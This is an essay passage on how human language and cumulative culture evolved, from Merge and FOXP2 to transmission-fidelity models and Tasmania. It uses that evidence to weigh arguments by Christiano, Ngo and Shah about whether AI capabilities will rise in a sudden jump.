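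They call the framework biocultural because it attributes language partly to culture. Deaf children who have no access to a sign language invent gestures at home, and even without other signers they tend to put them in a consistent order, such as "grape" before "eat". When such children in Nicaragua first came together in the 1980s, they developed a stable shared vocabulary. The next groups of children added more structure. To describe a ball bouncing down a hill, early signers typically showed the bouncing and the descent in one movement, while later signers typically used a separate sign for each, which they could reuse in other combinations. These changes took only a few decades, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain them.

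Experimenters have seen something similar in baboons, which have no culturally transmitted language. They rewarded each baboon for reproducing visual patterns and gave its attempts to the next baboon to copy. The patterns were random at first and became more systematic as they were passed on. Computer models suggest a possible explanation, which is that if every learner slightly prefers orderly patterns, repeated copying can amplify the effect until the result looks like the product of a strict innate rule.

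Genes could then adapt to the language that culture had produced. In this feedback, called gene–culture coevolution, culture changes which genes selection favours, and those genes change what culture is possible. A more complex language would favour children who learned it easily, and their descendants could sustain an even more complex one.

The history of the Nicaraguan signers shows that not every feature of language needs its own mutation, so on either account less of language has to be explained by genetic change. But because the signers had modern human brains, their history can't show how language began among hominins who lacked them.

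### Can anyone have half of Merge?

Berwick and Chomsky argue that no series of small steps could lead from a limited number of sentences to an unlimited number. In their view, a creature either has Merge or lacks it, so Merge must have appeared all at once.

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be simple to describe and still depend on many genetic changes. They note that the reasoning they are answering could also be used to argue that walking on two legs came from one mutation, since half of it is hard to imagine. They also suggest that our ancestors might first have been able to combine separate items, as in {*the*, *apples*}, and only later to combine a phrase with one of its own parts, as in the question about what boys eat.

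Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that each of these stages is Merge with an added restriction, and so is more complicated than Merge itself. They see no evidence that either stage came before Merge. But they accept that many evolutionary steps preceded Merge, and that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history. This leaves them the weaker argument that a single step is the simplest hypothesis and that there was little time for more steps.

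Unlimited combination is also an idealisation. Most people can follow "the cat the dog chased escaped" but get lost in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", which repeats the same construction. How deeply people can nest phrases in practice depends on memory, which can improve by degrees. Berwick and Chomsky separate the combining operation from its use, but natural selection can act only on what a creature does with it.

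### How likely is one large mutation?

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, put the argument about time into numbers. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and a very large advantage for anyone with Merge. They then split the question in two. A mutation first has to arise, and it then has to spread to everyone instead of dying out with its first few carriers.

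Let *s* be the advantage, so that *s* = 0.1 means 10 percent more offspring and *s* = 1 means twice as many. In all but very small populations, the chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone is close to 1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)), where *e* is about 2.718. Large advantages are much rarer than small ones. In the model, the chance that a helpful mutation has an advantage of at least *s* is *e*^(−30*s*). These formulas give the following figures.

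| Advantage (*s*) | Chance that a helpful mutation is at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 74 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 in 3 million | 33 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 in 11 trillion | 49 percent |

A mutation that doubled the number of offspring would very likely spread but would almost never arise, while mutations with very small benefits arise easily but usually disappear. The most likely route is therefore through mutations of intermediate benefit. When de Boer and colleagues simulated a total gain of 100 percent, nearly every run included at least one step of 10 to 40 percent. The average step under these formulas is 6 or 7 percent, so about fifteen would be enough. Several can spread at the same time, and if one dies out, a similar mutation will probably arise later. Lack of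 time is therefore no reason to prefer an explanation based on a single mutation.

The number 30 in the second formula is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a small set of mutations in a virus, because nobody has comparable data for humans. The virus data gave values between 37 and 53, and the team chose 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. Even with a value of 10, only 1 in 22,000 helpful mutations would produce a doubling.

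A more serious limitation is that the calculation measures offspring, not ability. If Merge gave the first person who had it only 10 percent more children, a single mutation could easily have produced it, and the objection would be much weaker. An advantage that small is quite possible, since a mind that can form endless new thoughts may have few practical uses for them at first. Berwick and Chomsky could keep their single mutation by dropping the claim that its immediate advantage was enormous. They would still need the advantage to come from private thought, because a mutation that helps only when other people share it is much less likely to spread from one person.

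### What became of FOXP2

For some years one gene, FOXP2, seemed to provide direct evidence of a recent change. In 2001 researchers found a mutation in it in fifteen members of one family, across three generations, who had trouble making the rapid mouth movements needed for speech. In 2002 two teams reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version at two points. The variation around the gene also suggested a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. In a sweep, a helpful variant spreads so fast that it carries the neighbouring DNA with it, which leaves little variation nearby.

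The first difficulty came in 2007, when researchers found both FOXP2 protein changes in DNA from Neanderthals, whose ancestors had separated from ours long before the supposed sweep. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues then re-examined the sweep in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018). The original evidence had come from parts of the gene in only 20 people. They used larger sets of genomes and a statistic that becomes strongly negative after a sweep. When they pooled 53 people from around the world, about three-quarters of them non-African, the value was unusually low, at −1.3. When they analysed Africans and non-Africans separately, the values rose to about −0.6 and −0.7, which were normal for each group. The apparent sweep had come from the mixture of people in the sample.

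In a second dataset, non-Africans still had a value that looked unusually low for the small part of the gene that the 2002 work had examined. But a sweep confined to non-Africans could not explain an ability that all humans share. A test for much older selection was inconclusive.

FOXP2 still matters for speech. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, notes that fish, reptiles, birds and rodents have similar versions of the gene, and that zebra finches sing differently when experimenters reduce its activity in one part of the brain. Fisher, who worked on the 2001 discovery and one of the 2002 papers, now describes FOXP2 as one piece of a very elaborate puzzle.

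More recent genetic work also points to an older history. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026) links spoken language ability to stretches of DNA that changed quickly in human ancestors before the split from Neanderthals. The first sample had 350 people, and the follow-up samples had more than 100,000 in total. According to the University of Iowa (2026), these stretches make up less than a tenth of a percent of the genome but have about 200 times as much influence on language ability as any other region. This fits the premise that a small genetic change can have a large effect, but not the idea that the change was recent. The evidence is indirect, because a gene that everyone shares could be essential to language without explaining why some people are better at it than others.

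### A latest date for language

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, estimated a minimum age for language using the same test that counts against Klein's proposed mutation of 50,000 years ago. Every human population has language, so the ability should be older than the first lasting split between populations, when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from everyone else. They collected 15 genetic studies of when this split happened, and the middle estimate was about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

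Language ability existed by 135,000 years ago at the latest, but it could have begun earlier. All human populations also walk upright, so the same reasoning would show that humans did so by 135,000 years ago, though hominins had already been walking upright for millions of years.

Even as a latest possible date, this figure is approximate. The upper estimates in the 15 studies range from 110,000 to 210,000 years, and *What is human language, when did it evolve* gives 150,000 to 200,000 by the same argument. The split still rules out an origin 80,000 years ago, unless the ability spread later through interbreeding. Ian Tattersall, a palaeoanthropologist who co-wrote the 2014 essay with Berwick and Chomsky, is also one of Miyagawa's co-authors.

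### Could Neanderthals talk?

If Neanderthals had language, it probably goes back to the ancestor they shared with us. Their bones are some evidence that they had it, but not proof. A Neanderthal from Kebara in Israel had a hyoid very like a modern human's. The hyoid is a small throat bone that supports the tongue, and a study of this one's internal structure supported the idea that its owner spoke. Bolhuis and colleagues object that being able to make speech sounds doesn't prove that someone had language.

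Researchers also disagree about which sounds Neanderthals could make. *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics* describes early computer reconstructions in which a Neanderthal could not produce the vowels "ah", "ee" and "oo". A later team's simulations gave Neanderthals the full human range. But *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* reports the objection that this method assumes human tongue shapes, so it would give any vocal tract the full range. The dispute matters more for speech than for language, since sign languages are complete languages and use no vowels.

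An ear suited to speech is no sign that its owner spoke. Archaeology's *Neanderthal Hearing* (2021) describes how a team led by Mercedes Conde-Valverde reconstructed the inner ears of Neanderthals and of their probable forerunners from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, who lived 430,000 years ago. The team concluded that Neanderthals could hear and produce speech much as we do, and one member, Ignacio Martínez, told Binghamton University that this was a conclusive answer. It now looks much less conclusive, because *Auditory thresholds compatible with optimal speech reception* reports measurements in which the outer and middle ears of chimpanzees and bonobos carry the frequencies of speech better than human ears do.

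Neanderthals' behaviour may be better evidence of language than their anatomy. At least some of them made complex tools and fire, skills that would be easier to teach with words. They probably had some form of spoken language, but no fossil or tool can show whether they put one sentence inside another. If they did, full language was not enough to give a species control of the planet.

### Sudden origin and sudden effect

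Evidence against a single mutation doesn't necessarily count against a threshold, because an ability can take half a million years to develop and still have a sudden effect when its last part becomes good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they mention a combination in which every part had to be good enough.

The argument about AI depends on a sudden effect, but most versions of it don't require a sudden origin. Developers might steadily improve memory, planning and communication for years, then find that one more ordinary improvement makes the whole system far more powerful. A sudden origin matters mainly to people who expect a laboratory to stumble on one missing insight. The evolution of language offers little support for that view, because the idea that a single mutation produced language remains a conjecture, and the best-known genetic evidence for a recent change has not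 held up.

The evidence that language had a sudden effect is also weak. Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language triggered the spread of symbolic behaviour about 100,000 years ago. That is about 35,000 years after the latest date by which they think humans had the capacity for language, though the uncertainty in that date means the gap could be anywhere from 15,000 to 55,000 years. Even the shortest delay is about 600 generations. If Dediu and Levinson are right about the age of language, the delay was about 400,000 years.

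A defender of the view that language was the decisive step can reply that language first sped up the growth of knowledge, and that faster growth from a tiny base would take a long time to show. To test this, archaeologists would have to compare the pace of invention before and after language appeared, but so far they have only a latest possible date for its appearance.

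## Can a small change in learning start cumulative culture?

Speech, teaching, patience and a good memory all make copying more accurate. If a slight improvement in copying was enough to make knowledge accumulate over generations, the decisive change in human evolution could have been small, early and almost invisible to archaeologists. Researchers can't rerun human evolution to test this, so they have built mathematical models of how skills spread, improve and disappear. In most of these models, the outcome depends mainly on transmission fidelity, which is how accurately one individual copies a skill or idea from another, or on the number of people who learn from each other.

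### How long does a skill survive?

In the simplest case, each person who has a skill passes it on to one learner, who copies it successfully with probability *p*. The skill then reaches 1/(1 − *p*) people on average, counting the first. That is 10 people when *p* is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. Halving the error rate doubles the average life of the skill, which gives people twice as long to improve it. The average rises steeply as *p* approaches 1, but there is no threshold, because the skill is always lost eventually unless copying is perfect.

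A true threshold appears if each person has several learners. Suppose everyone who has the skill teaches *n* others. Each bearer then produces *np* new bearers on average, and this product works like *k* in the nuclear reaction described earlier. The tradition dies out if *np* is below 1 and can persist if it is above 1. With two learners each, the threshold is a fidelity of 0.5. Over fifty generations, a thousand bearers dwindle to about five at a fidelity of 0.45 but grow to about 117,000 at 0.55, provided there are enough people to teach.

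Even in this case, crossing the threshold has only a small effect at first. At a fidelity of 0.51, a skill that starts with one person has about an 8 percent chance of lasting indefinitely, because most new traditions disappear through bad luck within a few generations. The chance rises to 33 percent at 0.55 and 99 percent at 0.90.

Most techniques also have several steps, and a learner who gets one step wrong may end up with nothing useful. If people copy each step correctly with probability *p*, they copy a whole technique of *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*. If each person who knows the technique has two learners, it can persist only if *p*^*k* is above 0.5.

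| Chance of copying one step correctly | Longest technique that can persist |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps |

Each technique has a sharp threshold, but the thresholds lie at different levels of fidelity. A population whose copying slowly improved could therefore keep longer and longer techniques, and culture would not take off at any single moment. The toolmaking sequences that Paige and Perreault studied grew from at most 4 steps to as many as 18 over three million years. On these made-up assumptions, this growth would require fidelity per step to rise only from about 0.84 to 0.96.

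### Gains against losses

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) uses a simulation to compare fidelity with inventiveness. Each simulated group starts with two basic skills and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, it invents one of ten possible basic skills from scratch, combines two skills it has, modifies one, or loses one. The rate of loss stands in for fidelity, because badly copied skills disappear sooner. Lewis and Laland ran ten groups for each combination of rates.

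Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events. The number and complexity of skills rose greatly as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. In separate analyses, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, and the rate of combination explained 30 percent. The rate of invention from scratch made no significant difference.

Lewis and Laland concluded that there may be a minimum fidelity for cumulative culture, but the figure of 0.5 comes largely from how they set up the simulation. Each event normally adds or removes one skill, so if a share *r* of events are losses, the stock changes by 1 − 2*r* per event on average. That is zero when *r* is 0.5 and a gain of 0.2 when *r* is 0.4. Over 5,000 events, these small gains add up to a difference of 1,000 skills between the two settings. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and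 Laland varied the rates independently. But they had no data on how accurately any species copies, so the simulation can't show whether an actual species is above or below the minimum.

Falling below the critical loss rate didn't guarantee lasting growth either. Lewis and Laland show two sets of runs with the same loss rate of 0.4, adjusted so that groups with more skills also had more events. When 30 percent of events were inventions from scratch, the number of skills levelled off. When only 10 percent were, and groups combined and modified their skills more often, the number grew exponentially. This is probably because the ten basic skills soon ran out, whereas groups could always keep modifying the skills they had.

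High fidelity need not mean exact imitation. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that learners who copy partly by trial and error may pass on a behaviour more reliably, because they can adjust it when conditions vary. Some accumulation can occur with even simpler abilities. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* describes simulated travellers whose routes improve over the generations without sophisticated communication or thought, much as homing pigeons' routes do.

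### How many learners does a skill need?

A skill can decline even if nobody forgets it, because learners usually end up worse than the person they learned from. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, calculated how many learners a group needs to make up for this. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but results vary, and *β* measures how widely. Through luck or experiment, a few learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation then copies the best of them. If *N* people learn the skill, its average level changes in each generation by

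−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many results to choose from. The average rises only if *N* is larger than *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard the skill is to copy. When it is 7, about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copied, and the critical number of learners is 616. When it is 8, only one in 3,000 does, and the critical number is 1,674. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of *β*.

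| Number of learners | *α*/*β* = 7 | *α*/*β* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +1.1 |

So a community of 1,000 learners would keep getting better at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one. Lowering the ratio from 8 to 7 has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7, so a small improvement in learning can replace a large increase in population.

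Crossing this threshold changes skill from declining to improving, but it doesn't produce a burst of progress. Just above the critical number, skill improves so slowly that people would hardly notice. Accurate copying also isn't enough for progress in this model. If everyone copied perfectly, *α* and *β* would both be zero and the skill would never improve. Progress depends on learners making different mistakes and on others recognising the mistakes that happen to improve the skill.

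### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

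Some of the difference seems to have arisen after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer.

Henrich assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else but had lost contact with most of the people they could have learned from. From an estimated 4,000 inhabitants, he left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without the elderly. In his model, a group of that size could keep improving simple skills while losing complex ones, which would explain why stone tools improved as bone tools disappeared.

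He also considered whether the lost tools had stopped being useful in a cold coastal climate. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar climate and also hunted seals, but they used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had food-getting tools as simple as the Tasmanians'. This comparison suggests that isolation mattered more than cold, though with so few cases, other differences could be responsible.

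Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute much of this account. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easily made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, all of which were harder to make. They also had a rich tradition of songs, dances and stories. If a shortage of learners had destroyed their most difficult skills, the bone points should have outlasted many of these.

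Henrich describes Tasmanian boats as crude rafts that women had to swim beside, while Vaesen and colleagues describe the same boats as seaworthy bark canoes. Many of the items on Henrich's list are also ones that Tasmanians either lost or never had. If they never had a tool, its absence may show that isolation kept new ideas out, but it isn't evidence that a skill decayed. Tasmania is therefore much weaker evidence for a critical population size than its fame suggests.

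### Does population size matter elsewhere?

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children often learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only a parent, or copied whatever most others did, population size had no effect on skill. Henrich had allowed for some learning from parents and found that it slowed change without moving the threshold. These results are compatible, because population size also drops out of his formula if nobody copies the most skilled person. The disagreement is about how often people in the past learned from talented strangers, and estimates for living societies vary widely. Some studies attribute 70 to 80 percent of craft learning to parents, while others suggest that parents explain only about 5 percent of the differences between adults.

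The model does not allow for people who are losing a skill to practise more, trade with neighbours or accept poorer results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as environmental risk or how often people moved. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one among 10 groups in Oceania and the other among 45 food-producing societies. The other six found no such link. Even the two positive results are ambiguous, because larger societies tend to have more specialists, who can spend more time on one craft.

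Explanations of behavioural modernity based on population growth have a similar problem. In 2009 Adam Powell and his colleagues used a version of Henrich's model to argue that complex behaviour appeared in each region once the population was dense enough. But Vaesen and colleagues cite later genetic estimates that the African population was shrinking during the supposed transition there, and that the European population was at a historic low when complex tools appeared.

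Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defended the link between population and culture, partly by citing a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game about making arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, other laboratory work has found that accumulation is also more likely when people can teach or talk, and when groups are only partially connected. Participants don't need to understand why a solution works, as long as they copy successful ones.

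These experiments show that group size can matter when people can see and copy good solutions. They can't confirm a threshold of several hundred learners, because the largest groups had 16 people and played for only a short time.

The findings on partial connection also suggest that *N* depends on how people are connected as well as how many there are. Migliano and Vinicius note that in simulations, a large, fully connected population loses few skills, but the same solution spreads to everyone, which leaves little to combine. Isolated groups develop different solutions but are more likely to lose them. Hunter-gatherer camps avoid both problems because people live in small groups but keep moving between them. Knowledge can also be spread across many people. Members of one BaYaka population in Congo knew 32 medicinal plants between them, although no individual knew them all.

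### The start-up problem

A model that assumes people copy well does not explain how they came to do so. In 1996 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described why natural selection has difficulty producing this ability. The first individual born with a talent for copying complex skills has no one to copy them from. It has to grow and maintain extra brain tissue but gains almost nothing from it, so the talent tends to die out. If the talent were already common, there would be complex skills to copy, and selection would preserve the talent.

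Suppose the talent reduces a carrier's number of offspring by 2 percent, and a fully developed culture would increase it by 10 percent. If the amount of culture available is proportional to the share *f* of the population with the talent, the talent's net benefit is 0.10*f* − 0.02. This is negative until a fifth of the population has the talent and positive after that. A species could remain below this threshold for millions of years, even though all its members would be better off above it.

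This could help explain why social learning is common in animals but extensive cumulative culture is rare. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) describes another obstacle. In its model, accurate copying evolves when learning alone is demanding and infrequent, and it persists best when skills are simple and problems are easy, which is when accumulated knowledge is least necessary.

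The start-up problem has several possible solutions. The ability to infer what others are thinking could have evolved first for rivalry and deception, and later helped with copying. Copying could also have become more accurate without any new mental ability. Migliano and Vinicius argue that chimpanzees can imitate but seldom get close enough to others for long enough to do so, because dominant animals don't tolerate being watched. If early hominins became more tolerant, they could have copied more accurately with much the same brains.

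### Brains and knowledge in a feedback loop

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a larger simulation in which brains, knowledge and group size all change together. It rests on three assumptions:

- A larger brain is costly.
- A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge.
- Useful knowledge helps its owner survive or have more offspring.

The simulation usually begins with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who have small brains and no knowledge. Each individual learns alone or from its parent, and may then learn again, alone or from someone else in its parent's generation. One in ten moves to another group. Survivors have offspring that inherit their brain size and tendency to learn from others, with occasional mutations. The simulation runs for 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years.

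An individual with an empty brain of size *b* dies before reproducing with probability *b*²/10,000. The risk is 1 percent for a brain of size 10, 25 percent for size 50 and 100 percent for size 100. Knowledge reduces this risk, and how much depends on how strongly the environment rewards knowledge. At a moderate reward, filling a brain of size 50 with knowledge lowers the risk from 25 percent to about 9 percent. A group whose members have average knowledge *A* can support about 10 + 10*A* individuals, so it can grow from 10 to 60 as *A* rises from 0 to 5.

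These rules create a feedback loop. With more knowledge, a population can sustain larger brains and larger groups. Larger groups contain more knowledge to copy, which favours individuals who learn from others and have room to store what they learn. Püschel and colleagues thought this kind of feedback would fit their fossil data.

Most simulated species never reached this stage. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a culture as cumulative only if a typical individual had less than a 0.1 percent chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. Several conditions had to hold together:

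- **Fidelity.** When the runs began with everyone learning socially, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once learners retained more than 85 percent of what their model knew. When they began with individual learners, which the team considers more realistic, fidelity had to be nearly 100 percent.
- **Individual ability.** If individuals learned too well alone, they had little reason to copy. If they learned too badly, there was little worth copying.
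- **Environment.** Knowledge had to bring enough food or safety to pay for a larger brain.
- **Reproduction.** The best-informed individuals had to have slightly more offspring than others, but not many more. Under strong competition, brains grew through individual learning, and populations often died out.

The difference between 85 and nearly 100 percent is another instance of the start-up problem, since a species that already learns socially can enter the loop with much less accurate copying than one that doesn't. The team acknowledges that the rules put social learners at a disadvantage, because they could miss the second round of learning, so the need for near-perfect copying may be exaggerated.

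The condition on individual ability is also relevant to the dispute over whether humans are mainly better thinkers or better copiers. In this model, social learners need clever ancestors who found things out for themselves. Culture then favours larger brains, which also improve individual learning.

The simulation has important limits. Fidelity stays fixed throughout each run, although it should evolve too. Knowledge is a single quantity, so simulated individuals can't combine two different skills. The model also produces a temporary fall in brain size as social learners take over, because they can use others' discoveries without the large brains needed to make their own. Average hominin skull volumes show no such fall before brains grew in *Homo*, though the fossil record is so sparse that a brief one could be missing.

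### Genes that follow culture

Joseph Henrich, who helped build this simulation, gives a broader account of gene–culture coevolution in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), he credits human dominance to the technology and social arrangements produced by cultural evolution rather than to individuals' innate cleverness. In his view, these changed the environment in which genes were selected. For instance, once people relied on cooked food, they no longer needed such large guts and teeth, and the energy they saved could support a larger brain. A larger brain could then hold more techniques for finding and preparing food.

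The best-documented example of such feedback, the ability of some adults to digest milk sugar, is much more recent. Most mammals lose this ability after weaning, but many adults keep it in several populations with a long history of dairying. Keeping animals for milk favoured genetic variants that let adults drink it. This proves that culture can redirect selection within a few thousand years. Whether culture drove the growth of the brain remains unproven, and the evidence for it is mainly that the timing and the models fit.

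Culture can also improve copying directly. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that genes, or genes and culture together, produced the early improvements in copying fidelity, such as social tolerance and language, and that later improvements were cultural. These included simpler steps, general principles that help learners check what they have learned, and formal teaching. Better copying lets a society keep more knowledge, including knowledge about how to teach, which improves copying further. This second loop can run far faster than the first because it doesn't require genetic change.

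### Bursts without new brains

Even a sudden burst of inventions doesn't require any change in the inventors. In 2015 Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman published a model in which some inventions are rare leaps that don't depend on existing tools. Each leap makes a set of related tools easy to invent, and people can also combine tools from different sets. The model can produce long periods of little change with bursts of invention between them, even though people's brains and ability to learn stay the same.

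Suppose a leap occurs every 5,000 years on average, and people find ten related tools within the next 200 years. Nearly all invention then takes place in about 4 percent of the time. An archaeologist who found one of these bursts might suspect that a mutation or the arrival of a new species caused it.

The model can also produce sudden losses. If only a few specialists know a set of skills, their deaths can remove the whole set, and a change in the environment can make many tools useless at once. Such losses could explain short-lived traditions such as the Still Bay points. But a shrinking population or gaps in excavation could produce the same pattern, so we can't identify the cause from the pattern alone.

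### Where were real hominins?

The models show that a small change in learning can start cumulative culture, but also that the last small change before the threshold could have been something else, such as a larger population, more tolerant companions or a richer environment. A threshold in the models therefore doesn't imply that one new mental ability started cumulative culture.

Whether hominins crossed such a threshold depends on numbers that nobody knows. Henrich hoped that experiments would eventually measure *α* and *β* for different tools. The outcome is very sensitive to both. If researchers knew only that *α*/*β* for some skill was between 6 and 8, the critical number of learners could be anywhere from 227 to 1,674. Henrich's estimate of 800 to 1,000 learners in Tasmania falls inside that range, so the model would be consistent with either progress or decline there.

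The uncertainty is much greater for earlier hominins. To place the makers of the first handaxes above or below the threshold, researchers would need to know how far learners typically fell short of the person they copied, how much their results varied and how many people each could learn from. Stone tools show what successful learners made but are poor evidence of how many others tried and failed.

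## Did evolution produce a jump for reasons that AI development lacks?

Even if human ancestors crossed a threshold, AI may not have one like it. The argument from human origins works only if AI development resembles evolution in whatever respect produced the gain, and two critics, Paul Christiano and Quintin Pope, deny that it does. Both accept that human abilities rose quickly by evolutionary standards. Christiano thinks this happened because natural selection had not favoured those abilities before, while Pope thinks it happened because nearly everything earlier animals learned was lost when they died.

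### What evolution selected for

In a 2018 blog post about takeoff speeds, Christiano argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on technology, science or building on other chimpanzees' knowledge. Selection therefore did little to improve those abilities, and simple changes to a chimpanzee may improve them greatly. Once circumstances changed and the abilities began to matter for survival, selection could improve them quickly. Christiano expects nothing similar in AI, because developers want their systems to be useful throughout development. According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument that name in 2020.

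The general principle is that a process tends to steadily improve whatever it optimises, while other features can change abruptly. Christiano notes that this is also true of human technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time.

One objection is that selection always favours fitness, and intelligence has made humans extremely successful. Christiano replies that selection can't favour a skill for the benefit it will bring to an animal's distant descendants. He also argues that human intelligence mainly benefits groups, whereas selection acts on individuals, who gain very little by passing knowledge to the next generation.

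AI Impacts argues that evolution was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins. Population estimates fit that view, since for long periods human ancestors seem to have been no more numerous than the ancestors of chimpanzees. There may have been no jump in what evolution was selecting for until very recently.

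AI Impacts also argues that if someone had optimised for human-like success, it should have been possible to make creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable. Christiano went further in a podcast interview, saying that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably beat humans at both. If so, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be valuable, and people would notice its effects well before anything more powerful arrived. They would also have less time than they think before AI transforms the world, because it could do so before it matched humans in general.

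Christiano's argument weakens the evidence from human origins even if it is uncertain. He points out that the more plausible the argument is before we look at the human case, the less we can learn about intelligence from that case. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that intelligence naturally improves in leaps. Let *q* be the chance that, if intelligence naturally improves smoothly, changing selection pressures would still make the human rise look sudden. Seeing the human rise can then multiply the odds of leaps by at most 1/*q*. The 10 percent becomes at most 18 percent if *q* is 0.5, and at most 53 percent if *q* is 0.1.

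### Why other animals have so little culture

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) split Christiano's argument into two claims. Ngo gave a 50 percent probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along, and 30 percent to the claim that AI developers, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable.

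If the argument needs both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo did not draw that conclusion. He considered the two questions closely related and his numbers very rough, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Ngo assessed the claim about evolution by asking why chimpanzees have so little culture despite their good general and social skills. He considered three explanations.

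| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until an animal's other abilities are well developed | 40 percent | Usefulness could rise sharply even if developers aim for it |
| Culture would have been useful, but selection was badly placed to produce it | 45 percent | Supports Christiano |
| Cultural skills are complex and depend on a long build-up of other skills | 15 percent | An important skill could arrive quickly once its prerequisites exist |

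Ngo supports the explanation in the top row by citing the finding that a small gain in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. He also cites Robin Dunbar's work linking brain growth to larger social groups, where culture may be more valuable.

The middle explanation depends on culture requiring more than one individual. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, a speaker may lie, and a listener who gets useful information may never return the favour. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are a sufficient explanation, because many kinds of altruism overcame similar ones by starting among relatives. He still gives this explanation the most weight, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

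Boyd and Richerson described a start-up problem in which a talent for copying is of little use until it is common. This makes the middle explanation more likely than Ngo's discussion suggests. AI developers can avoid the problem, if they think to, by paying for a population of systems that learn from each other before any one system benefits.

### Shah's defence

Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that simple changes must have made apes better at culture, because otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. The question for AI is whether developers will miss such changes. Shah also objected to saying that evolution had overlooked something.

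Shah's example is a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to do new research on relativity and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps suddenly, while their ability in physics rises smoothly. The jump occurs because the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra before, not because they had been studying it badly. Shah argues that evolution, similarly, was not selecting for early forms of culture, whereas AI developers will be. He would expect continuous progress even if developers were as poor at optimising as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by how useful they were.

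The two also discussed a thought experiment about breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than human progress was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump. The experiment isolates their disagreement well, but nobody can run it. Raising chimpanzees in human homes is no substitute, because it shows that upbringing isn't enough but doesn't show how many generations of breeding would be needed.

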